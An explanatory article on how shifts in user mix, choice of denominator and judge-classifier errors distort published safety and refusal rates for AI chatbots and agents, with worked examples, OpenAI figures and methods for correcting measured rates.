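# How changes in users and uses distort safety rates for deployed AI systems

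## How an overall safety rate can fall while risk rises for every group of users

Companies that offer AI systems to the public, and their regulators, often judge safety by a rate. A chatbot developer may track the share of requests that the chatbot refuses, or the share of conversations that go wrong. A driverless car operator counts crashes per million miles. If the rate falls from one half-year to the next, most readers will conclude that the system has become safer.

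A fall in the overall rate may mean that the system has become safer, but the rate alone cannot establish this. The rate depends on both how the system behaves in each kind of case and how common each kind is. If low-risk cases multiply faster than high-risk ones, the overall rate can fall even though the system behaves worse in every kind of case. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

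### The overall rate as a weighted average

*Exposure* is the number of users, conversations, messages, agent actions or miles over which an analyst counts harmful events, and it is the denominator of a safety rate. A *stratum* is a group of users or cases that the analyst defines in advance, such as personal advice or coding. The *stratum rate* is the number of harmful events in a stratum divided by its exposure. The *mix* is each stratum's share of total exposure, and a *composition shift* is a change in the mix between two periods or two systems. The *aggregate rate* is the total number of recorded harmful events across all strata divided by total exposure.

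Write $h_k$ for the harmful events in stratum $k$, $n_k$ for its exposure and $N$ for total exposure. The mix share is then $w_k = n_k/N$, the stratum rate is $r_k = h_k/n_k$, and the aggregate rate $R$ is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k h_k}{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{h_k}{n_k} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k .$$

So the aggregate rate is the average of the stratum rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the cases. This is an identity that involves no assumption about behaviour, and it holds for any division that puts each case in exactly one stratum.

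Take an invented chatbot whose conversations are either technical (coding, spreadsheets) or personal (health, relationships, distress).

| | January: conversations | January: harmful per 10,000 | January: harmful | July: conversations | July: harmful per 10,000 | July: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60 million | 1 | 6,000 | 250 million | 1.5 | 37,500 |
| Personal | 40 million | 20 | 80,000 | 50 million | 26 | 130,000 |
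| All | 100 million | 8.6 | 86,000 | 300 million | 5.6 | 167,500 |

Over the six months, the aggregate rate falls by 35%, while the technical rate rises by 50%, the personal rate rises by 30%, and the number of harmful conversations nearly doubles.

The overall rate fell because personal conversations, which had the higher rate, became a smaller share of the total. In January they made up 40% of conversations and contributed 0.40 × 20 = 8.0 of the overall 8.6. By July their rate had risen to 26, but their share had dropped to about 17%, so they contributed only 4.3. The contribution from technical conversations rose from 0.6 to 1.25. Personal conversations grew by 10 million, but their share shrank because technical conversations grew by 190 million.

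The same arithmetic can make a real improvement look like a decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from baseball in which batters have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones, yet appear to strike out more often than before. This happens because pitchers now throw a larger proportion of difficult pitches.

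### When a reversal can and cannot happen

Suppose the mix stays fixed. Then the change in the aggregate rate between January and July is

$$R_{\text{July}} - R_{\text{Jan}} = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,\text{July}} - r_{k,\text{Jan}}).$$

The shares $w_k$ are never negative and add up to 1, so if every stratum rate rises, every bracket is positive and so is the sum. With a fixed mix, the aggregate rate must therefore rise too. Had July kept January's 60/40 split, its aggregate rate would have been 11.3 per 10,000 instead of 5.6 (statisticians call this a standardised rate). Growth alone cannot make the aggregate rate fall while every stratum rate rises. If both kinds of conversation had tripled in number, the mix would have stayed the same and the aggregate rate would have risen with the stratum rates.

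Even with a fixed mix of users and uses, the overall rate can improve while risk rises slightly for most users, because a large improvement in one group can outweigh those small increases.

An average always lies between the lowest and highest of the numbers that go into it. If the lowest July stratum rate were above the highest January one, the aggregate rate would therefore rise no matter how the mix changed. In the example the two ranges overlap, because the July rate for technical conversations (1.5) is far below the January rate for personal conversations (20). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when the ranges overlap like this, there are always group sizes that produce a reversal.

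With July's stratum rates, the aggregate stays below January's 8.6 whenever personal conversations make up less than about 29% of the total. At a personal share of 30%, the aggregate would be 8.85, a rise of only 3%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that one stratum rate had risen by 30% and the other by 50%. An overall change that lies outside the range of the group changes is called the amalgamation paradox. It covers many more cases than full reversals, so an analyst who checks only for reversals will miss the rest.

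Full reversals may be rare in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman which suggest that they occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. It adds that this figure is only as useful as the sampling assumptions behind it. Those assumptions seem poor for a growing product, because a developer that signs one large software company as a customer shifts its mix of users sharply towards the low-risk group.

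### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions figures

Simpson's paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed it in a short 1951 paper, though others had noticed similar effects around 1900. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants for autumn 1973. Officials feared a discrimination lawsuit and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the data. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found no trace of the lawsuit that textbooks often say followed.

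*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, compared men and women within each department because each department ran its own admissions. It found little sign of bias against women within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, such as English, and men to departments that admitted a larger share, such as mechanical engineering. The arithmetic is the same as in the chatbot example, with men and women in place of January and July, and departments in place of topics as the strata.

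Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, compared admission rates for men and women across six departments with 4,526 applicants. They weighted each department's rates by its total number of applicants, so the averages for both sexes reflected the same mix of departments. The weighted average admission rate was 39% for men and 43% for women.

Berkeley is a slightly untidy example, though, because women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of those six departments (82% against 62% in one of them) and at a lower rate in the other two. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) reserve the term for data in which every group shows a clear difference in the same direction and the combined figures reverse or erase it. The January–July example meets that standard, but the six departments do not. Early Covid-19 figures reported in the Stanford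 Encyclopedia of Philosophy also meet it. A larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also prove that a reversal can keep appearing and disappearing without end as data accumulate. A cumulative dashboard that shows no reversal in March may well show one in June.

Many people misunderstand these tables. In a survey of university students described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% recognised that knowing which option has the higher rate in both subgroups does not determine which has the higher rate in the combined group. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) argues that the reversal surprises people because they read the figures causally, and no drug can harm men, harm women and help people in general. Pearl's theorem is that an action that makes an event more likely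 in every subpopulation must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reject this explanation of the surprise and argue that the error is about ratios and can be explained without causal ideas. Whichever explanation is right, the theorem applies to safety rates. If a new model makes both technical and personal conversations more dangerous without changing the proportion of each, it cannot make conversations safer overall.

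### Three claims that a falling rate can suggest

Someone who reads "8.6 in January, 5.6 in July" may conclude that the overall rate fell, that the rate fell in each group of users, or that the system made individual people safer. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may be very weak evidence for another.

The claim about the aggregate is true in the example. It describes the chance that a conversation picked at random from July's conversations is harmful. The claim about groups is false, because the rate rose in both groups.

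The claim about individuals is of a different sort, because it concerns something that did not happen. The *individual-level effect* of a system or safeguard is the difference it makes to one person, compared with what would have happened to that same person without it. If $Y_i(1)$ is the chance that person $i$ comes to harm with the system and $Y_i(0)$ the chance that the same person comes to harm without it, the effect is

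$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0),$$

and the system makes that person safer when the difference is negative. Nobody can observe both terms, because the person either had the system or did not. "Without it" also needs spelling out. The alternative might be January's model, the current model minus one safeguard, a search engine or no help at all, and the effect may have a different sign for each.

A stratum rate measures only what happened, so it cannot show whether a new model raised or lowered risk for the people who used it. Suppose that, among people who brought personal problems to the chatbot, the rate of harmful conversations rose from 20 per 10,000 with January's model to 26 with July's. Suppose also that the July users were in deeper trouble than the January users, and that January's model would have produced 30 harmful conversations per 10,000 with them. The new model then lowered their risk by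 4 per 10,000 on average. If January's model would have produced 22 with the same people, the new model raised their risk by 4, but the published rates would be the same.

Even that is only an average effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a cause can raise the probability of an outcome on average while lowering it considerably in many subpopulations. A safeguard that protects people on average may therefore still harm some of them.

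The rate for a single group of users is also an average, so it can hide differences within that group. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives an example in which an algorithm makes favourable decisions for men and women at the same rate, 50%, and also treats lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people equally. Yet lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women get fewer favourable decisions than the other two subgroups. An analyst who checked sex and skin tone separately would find nothing wrong. The paper adds that checking every combination doesn't solve the problem, because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and each subgroup soon has too few people to measure.

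### Choosing between the aggregate and the stratum rates

Whether to use the overall rate or the separate rates for each group depends on the question, and often on facts about cause and effect that no table contains, so splitting the data is not always right.

This difficulty already arises in the Berkeley case, because an applicant's sex probably affected admission partly by influencing which department he or she applied to. Comparing admission rates within departments helps show whether departments treated equally placed men and women differently, but the overall figures are the ones to use for finding out whether women ended up with a smaller chance of a graduate place for any reason, including their choice of department.

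Analysts of AI systems usually want to know whether a change, such as a new model or safeguard, caused harm to rise or fall. Suppose a new model arrived in the same month as a large group of programmers, who signed up for unrelated reasons. Topic is then a *confounder*, because the mix of topics differs between the old model's conversations and the new model's, and topic affects harm on its own. The analyst should compare the two models within each topic.

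Now suppose the change is a safeguard that spots distress and puts people in touch with a helpline, and that these people then bring fewer personal problems to the chatbot. Topic is now a *mediator*, a step between the safeguard and its result. An analyst who compares only personal conversations with and without the safeguard will miss the harm it prevented by moving people elsewhere. If the two groups were alike to begin with, it is better to compare everyone who had the safeguard with everyone who did not, across all topics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical parallel. Contraceptive pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. An analysis that holds pregnancy fixed would therefore miss part of the pill's effect on clotting.

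These two situations can produce the same numbers. Pearl's test, the back-door criterion, relies on a diagram of what causes what. A variable is a sound basis for splitting the data if the change under study does not affect it, and if holding it fixed blocks every path that links the change to the outcome through a cause of the change. Topic meets the first condition in the programmers example but not in the helpline example.

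Splitting a rate or average by group can also mislead when the boundaries between groups move. Between 1992 and 2002 the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, while the average fell within every band of school grades. Schools had started to give higher grades, which moved the best students in each band into the band above and lowered the band averages even though students had not got worse.

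The same problem could affect the chatbot figures. If the operator had relabelled 10 million of the milder personal conversations, with 5 harmful per 10,000, as technical in January, the technical rate would have risen from 1 to about 1.6 and the personal rate from 20 to 25. These increases are close to those seen in July, but the conversations themselves would have been the same. The aggregate would have stayed at 8.6 and would have been the figure to trust.

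Splitting data into finer groups does not reliably give a more accurate answer. In an example of Pearl's, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each group of the same age and parental income. Pearl also shows that in some causal structures neither the combined nor the divided table gives the right answer, because another cause is unaccounted for. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay wonder whether such cases are only a mathematical curiosity, since they found none among the published examples of the paradox. But such cases are probably the norm for deployed AI systems. An operator may change the model, the safeguards and the customers all at once between January and July, and a split by topic cannot capture how distressed a person was before their first message.

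## Fix what is counted, what it is divided by and how it is detected

The January–July example used one conversation as the unit and assumed a correct count of the harmful ones. A real operator has to decide what to count, what to divide the count by, and how to find the harmful cases among millions of others. If one of these choices changes between two reports, or if new traffic affects the detector's accuracy, the published rate can change even when the risk has not.

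### Users, conversations, messages and agent actions

OpenAI has published rates for the same problem with two denominators. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The two figures differ because a user counts after a single message that shows such signs, while all of that user's other messages still go into the message total. If $u$ is the share of users with signs and $m$ the share of messages, then

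$$m = u \times \frac{a}{b},$$

where $a$ is the average number of messages with signs among the users who have any, and $b$ is the average number of messages per user over everybody. OpenAI's figures put $a/b$ at about one-seventh. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, a user with signs of psychosis or mania would have sent about 10 that showed them. This is rough, because the published figures are rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from about one-fifteenth to a little under a quarter.

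The formula also shows how one rate can change while the other stays the same. If people start using the chatbot for office work and send twice as many messages, $b$ doubles and the message rate halves, even though the same number of people are in distress. If people in distress start having longer conversations about it, the message rate rises, again without a change in the number of people.

For suicide, OpenAI reports rates of 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but dividing one by the other would be misleading because the message figure uses a wider definition. The user figure covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

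A rate per user also depends on the period it covers. A weekly share of 0.15% could correspond to a yearly share of about 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, or about 7.8%, if different people show them each week and the user base stays the same.

Messages are a reasonable unit for harms that a single reply can do, such as giving instructions for making a poison, but a poor one for harms that develop slowly. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that safety tests for mental health should assess the whole dialogue, because a user can drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. However, a rate per conversation rises as conversations get longer. With a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per message, about 0.1% of ten-message conversations contain a harmful message, compared with about 0.5% of fifty-message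 conversations.

Software agents carry out tasks through many actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and a developer can change the number of actions without changing the task. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per task and one harmful action in every 100 tasks, or one per 10,000 actions. The next version splits the same task into 200 smaller actions and still takes one harmful action in every 100 tasks. The rate per action has halved to one per 20,000, but the user's risk per task is the same.

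Social media companies have had to make similar choices. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to posts that broke a given rule, so each of these posts counts in proportion to its views. The paper also mentions a complementary measure, user reach, which is the share of daily users who saw at least one such post. The rate per view can be high while reach is low, because a few heavy users can account for most views of these posts.

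A rate doesn't show the size of the problem, whatever its denominator, so a report should also give the count. A constant rate of 0.15% means 1.2 million people at 800 million weekly users and 1.8 million at 1.2 billion. A helpline would have to answer the extra 600,000 people even though the rate hadn't changed. These figures are arithmetic on assumed user totals, not measurements for 2026.

### Three kinds of number in OpenAI's post

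OpenAI's post reports three kinds of number, each with a different denominator. *Prevalence* is the share of users or messages with signs of a problem. The *change in production traffic* is the fall in the rate of responses that did not fully meet OpenAI's standard when real users raised these subjects. The *test score* is the share of acceptable responses on a set of deliberately hard cases.

| | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in substandard responses in real traffic | Test score, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
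|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% to 97% |

Prevalence describes what users bring to the chatbot, so it could rise or fall even if the model responds in the same way. The falls in the share of poor responses in real traffic do concern the model's behaviour, but OpenAI published them without the starting rates. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, so a reader cannot work out how many people still received a poor response. These falls may also depend partly on the mix of problems, because the share of poor responses will drop if users bring easier ones.

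The test avoids that last difficulty by giving both models similar hard cases, but its results are weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI chose cases that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. On the psychosis and mania test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the estimated drop in real traffic was 65%. The two drops measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other.

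The baselines differ too. OpenAI measured the changes in traffic against the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025, but its clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, so even human judgments are somewhat inconsistent.

OpenAI says that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop and as user behavior changes, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Anyone comparing a later figure with the 0.07% should therefore ask for both periods to be measured with the same definitions before calling the difference a trend. Some users appear in more than one category, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

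### Refusal rates need two denominators

An overall refusal rate is particularly hard to interpret because it combines correct and incorrect refusals. For example, a hypothetical chatbot receives a million requests in each of two periods. Harmful requests fall from 2% to 1% of traffic. The chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests in the first period and 85% in the second, while the share of benign requests it refuses rises from 1% to 1.5%.

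| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 18,000 (90%) | 8,500 (85%) |
| Benign requests | 980,000 | 990,000 |
| Refused | 9,800 (1%) | 14,850 (1.5%) |
| All refusals | 27,800 (2.78%) | 23,350 (2.34%) |

The overall refusal rate falls from 2.78% to 2.34%. The chatbot has become more cautious with harmless requests and less cautious with harmful ones. Had harmful requests stayed at 2% of traffic, the overall rate would have risen to 3.17%. A customer who finds the chatbot too cautious and welcomes the fall would be misreading the figure, as would a regulator who fears misuse and worries about the fall.

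The developer could also truthfully report that the chatbot answered 1,500 harmful requests per million in the second period, down from 2,000, but the rate fell because fewer people made harmful requests.

A useful report gives the percentage of harmful requests refused and, separately, the percentage of benign requests refused. This requires labeling each request as harmful or benign in a way that does not depend on whether the chatbot refused it. If the operator uses the same classifier to trigger refusals and to label requests, every harmful request the classifier misses will count as benign, and the chatbot will appear to refuse almost everything it should.

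Retries also complicate the count. A user who rephrases a refused question four times and is refused each time adds five to a count of refused requests but only one to a count of refused users. When requests are counted, a change in how often people retry will look like a change in the chatbot.

### How classifier errors depend on the mix

Nobody can read 300 million conversations, so operators use a classifier to flag those that look harmful. Often the classifier is another language model, known as a *judge*. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* $f$ is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. (*Specificity* is $1-f$.) If the true rate is $\pi$, the flagged rate is

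$$p = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

If 10 in every 10,000 conversations are harmful, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 8 of them and about 10 of the 9,990 harmless ones, for a total of about 18. If a change in traffic then lowers the false-positive rate to 0.02%, the classifier still flags 8 harmful conversations but only about 2 harmless ones. The flagged rate falls by about 44%, from 18 to 10 per 10,000, even though the rate of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

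The false-positive rate can fall like this with no change to the classifier, because it is an average over different kinds of harmless conversation. For example, the classifier might wrongly flag 1% of conversations with people writing fiction and none of the other harmless ones. If office workers join and fiction shrinks from 10% to 2% of harmless conversations, the false-positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.02%.

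False positives matter a great deal because the harm is rare. An OpenAI footnote compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Missed cases distort the estimate less, because missing a fifth of the harmful conversations lowers the measured rate by at most a fifth, while false positives can easily double it. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

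In the second half of the example, the flagged rate of 10 happens to equal the true rate because two false alarms cancel two missed cases. Errors also partly cancelled in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so its 24 errors changed the total count by only 8. A rate can be nearly right even when many individual flags are wrong, but it becomes inaccurate once the two kinds of error no longer balance.

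### The Rogan–Gladen correction and its limits

If the analyst knows both error rates, the equation for the flagged rate can be turned round to give the true one:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the first half of the example, subtracting the 10 expected false flags from the 18 flags per 10,000 and dividing by roughly 0.8 gives the true rate of 10 per 10,000.

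The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the analyst applies the old false-positive rate of 0.1% after traffic has changed, the calculation subtracts 10 from 10 and gives an estimate of zero harmful conversations. This is more misleading than the uncorrected figure, which showed a fall of 44%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the method stays accurate when the share of harmful cases differs between the hand-labelled sample and the traffic under study, as long as the judge's error rates on harmful cases and on harmless cases are each the same in both. The method therefore remains accurate after an influx of harmless conversations of the usual kinds, but fails if the new conversations are easier or harder to judge than the old ones.

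Estimating the false-positive rate of a rare-harm classifier also takes far more labels than one might expect. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty, and when harm is rare and the traffic sample is huge, the margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{f(1-f)/m_0}}{s-f},$$

where $m_0$ is the number of harmless conversations that people have checked by hand. With 10,000 of them, the margin in the example is about 8 per 10,000 around an estimate of 10. A real fall of a third would be lost in that.

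Most published calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 true negatives to estimate the specificity of a judge that compared peer reviews, and the judge misclassified three of the 94. The study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged fewer than 3.2% of cases. This rule may be sensible for a common outcome, but a safety team using it would report zero for every harm discussed in this section. In the audit of recommendation systems, one specificity estimate used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

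Weak judges also magnify errors. The denominator $s-f$ measures how well the judge tells harmful cases from harmless ones, and as it approaches zero, small errors in the numerator have a larger effect. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined comparisons of two models that relied on a single measurement of the judge's errors. On biology questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, one judge's $s-f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. In one case, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. This matters for safety trends because January's and July's figures usually come from different models, and the newer model may write harmful answers in a style that makes them harder for the judge to detect.

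Another method, prediction-powered inference, adds the average gap between human and judge labels in a hand-labelled sample to the judge's average. Fiedler found that a refined version gave steadier estimates than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was weak. Lee and colleagues found that the basic version becomes biased when the share of true cases in the hand-labelled sample differs from the share in traffic. Drawing a fresh random sample each period largely addresses both objections, but it costs more.

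No correction helps if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions for customers and found that it caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. Where it flagged one conversation turn in ten, the true rate might have been anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is only illustrative, because sensitivity has to use the same unit as the flagged rate, and the study measured sensitivity per type of defect while the flagged rate was per turn.

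Pinterest's routine is a reasonable model for operators. Staff check a random part of each day's sample by hand, drawn the same way as the main sample so that the error rates apply to current traffic. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the false-positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

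### Changes in the judge and in its inputs

Small differences in the wording of a judge model's instructions can shift the measured rate by more than the change that a safety report is meant to detect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess them under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the responses were identical.

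Much of this came from rewording alone. Among instructions with the same structure and the same description of the judge's role, DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject and the model. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests but did not change for harassment. GPT-4.1's overall rate varied by only 2.1 points. The models ranked safest and least safe kept their places, but some in the middle swapped.

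Zhang's experiment shows that an operator who rewrites the judge's instructions between two reports may create a trend where none exists. It cannot show which wording is right, because Zhang had no human labels. The simplest protection is to keep a sample of the earlier conversations and run the new judge on it. Pinterest records which version of the rule and of the instructions produced each label, and periodically relabels old content so that the series stays comparable.

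Keeping the judge fixed is not enough if its inputs change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The monitor gave false alarms 4.3% of the time on harmless prompts like those in the reference set, and 23.4% of the time on a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the second rate to 2.6%.

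Creative writing was the main cause. The classifier scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, a more extreme result than the fiction example above. But Leong removed those prompts because they were probably mistakes in the supposedly harmless set, so 62% is not a clean false-positive rate. The experiment also covered only one classifier and fewer prompts than planned, and Leong calls it exploratory. It provides decent evidence that ordinary variety in harmless traffic can disrupt a safety monitor, but only weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products.

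An alarm from such a monitor means that the scores have changed. The cause could be more harm, a different mix of harmless requests or a less accurate classifier, and only fresh human labels can separate these. A monitor may also stay quiet when the model acting as judge has failed to produce scores. Reasoning models use part of their output limit on hidden working before they answer. When Leong limited three of them to 16 tokens (word fragments), none returned a valid safety score in 100 attempts. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would have carried on as normal, so an operator should publish the share of cases that the judge failed to score.

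### Incident counts have no denominator

Outsiders usually can't see a company's traffic, so many turn to public incident lists. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects news coverage of harm involving AI and merges reports of the same event into one entry. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October.

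These counts cannot give a rate, because the database has no record of how often people used AI without incident. The expected number of entries is roughly

$$\text{entries} = \text{exposure} \times \text{risk per use} \times \text{chance that a harm gets into the database}.$$

A 50% rise would result if use tripled, risk per use halved and coverage stayed the same, or if use and risk stayed the same and journalists covered 50% more cases. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny and that reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

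Dividing the count by an estimate of AI use would not correct it. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so nobody can match them to the use of a particular product. The database also covers everything from driverless cars to deepfake scams. The chance that an incident is recorded changes over time and differs between kinds of harm, just as the chance that a crash is reported changes with the reporting rules. Reports from a company's own users have similar gaps. At Pinterest, the measured share of bad views correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people do not report content they went looking for.

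Incident lists are still useful for finding harms that nobody thought to measure. Simon Mylius of the research group MIT FutureTech is working with the database on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance, which has long had to deal with incomplete reporting. Epidemiologists begin with a fixed case definition, so that cases don't rise merely because the definition has broadened. They also allow for delays, since counts for the most recent months are too low until late reports arrive.

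They can also estimate the number of unreported cases by comparing two lists, a technique called capture–recapture. Suppose a news database holds 200 cases of a certain harm, a register kept by doctors holds 100, and 20 cases appear in both. The news database then contains a fifth of the doctors' cases. If it also contains a fifth of all cases, the true total is about 1,000. This estimate is too low if the worst cases tend to appear on both lists, which seems likely when doctors and journalists both report deaths.

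That still produces a count. To get a rate, epidemiologists often follow a known population, such as all the patients of certain clinics. Morrin proposes something close to this for chatbots, to move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians would report suspected episodes, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to health records. The records would supply the number of patients, but the researchers would also need to know how many of the patients without an episode had been using a chatbot, which health records do not normally include.

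## Find out which users and uses have entered or left

A safety rate can change even when the operator keeps its definitions, denominators and classifier the same, because different people have started using the product or the same people now use it for different things. Before comparing two periods, an analyst should list who arrived, who left and whose use changed, and work out whether each change raises or lowers the overall rate.

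### How arrivals and departures move the rate

Suppose a new group accounts for a share $e$ of exposure once it has arrived and has a rate of $r_e$, while everyone else keeps the old aggregate rate $R$. The new aggregate rate is

$$R' = (1-e)R + e\,r_e = R + e\,(r_e - R).$$

If instead a group leaves that accounted for a share $x$ of the old exposure and had a rate of $r_x$, the rate among those who remain is

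$$R' = \frac{R - x\,r_x}{1-x} = R + \frac{x}{1-x}\,(R - r_x).$$

When a group of users arrives, it raises the aggregate rate if its own rate is above the current average and lowers it if its own rate is below. A group's departure has the opposite effect.

The invented chatbot had 5.6 harmful conversations per 10,000 in July. If 100 million of its 250 million technical conversations moved to a separate coding agent with its own statistics, the chatbot's rate would rise to 7.6. Nobody's risk would have changed, but a regulator who saw only the chatbot's figures might well open an investigation.

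| Change | Likely push on the aggregate rate | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| People join from new countries | Up if the model or its safeguards work worse in their languages | Active users by country and main language |
| The mix of ages changes | Up if newcomers are more vulnerable than existing users, otherwise down | Self-reported or estimated age |
| Coding and office work grow | Down | Conversations by topic |
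| Coding moves from the chatbot to an agent | Up for the chatbot | Use of both products by the same accounts |
| Existing users bring more personal problems | Up | Topics by month of joining |
| Users learn to phrase requests differently | Down for mistaken refusals, up if they learn to evade safeguards | Early and late prompts from the same accounts |
| Misusers move to other systems | Down | Accounts that go quiet after refusals, outside investigations |
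| Harmed users stop using the product | Down | Last date of use after a flagged conversation, surveys of former users |

These directions are starting guesses, and an analyst who can measure the group's own rate should use that instead. The analyst can start by sorting accounts into those active in both periods, only in the first, and only in the second. But accounts don't correspond exactly to people. Someone who loses an account and opens another looks like one departure and one arrival, and people who use a chatbot without logging in may not appear at all. Operators also remove or restrict users through bans and access tiers, and should count those departures separately from voluntary ones.

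### Measured changes in the use of ChatGPT and Claude

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of a chatbot's users, used automated classifiers to sort messages from a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's individual plans. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages rose from 451 million to about 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. The increase in that share came mainly from changes within each group of users who had joined at the same time, rather than from newcomers with more casual interests, so tracking sign-ups alone would have missed most of it.

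Non-work messages include recipes and sports results, so the 20-point rise in their share is not a 20-point rise in risky use. Only 1.9% of all messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An inventory for a safety report needs categories that differ in risk, and "work" and "non-work" are too broad for that.

Newcomers have still changed the user base a great deal. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that, among active users whose first names they could classify, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

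The spread continued in 2026. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), Africa and Asia have had the fastest relative growth since July 2023, and more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese increased their share the most in percentage terms. A safety classifier that works well in English may make more mistakes in these languages.

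The age mix is changing too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country, with gains of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. These figures cover only users who gave their age.

People also use the product more as they get used to it. In OpenAI's sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. This growth can lower a rate per message, as in the earlier office-work example.

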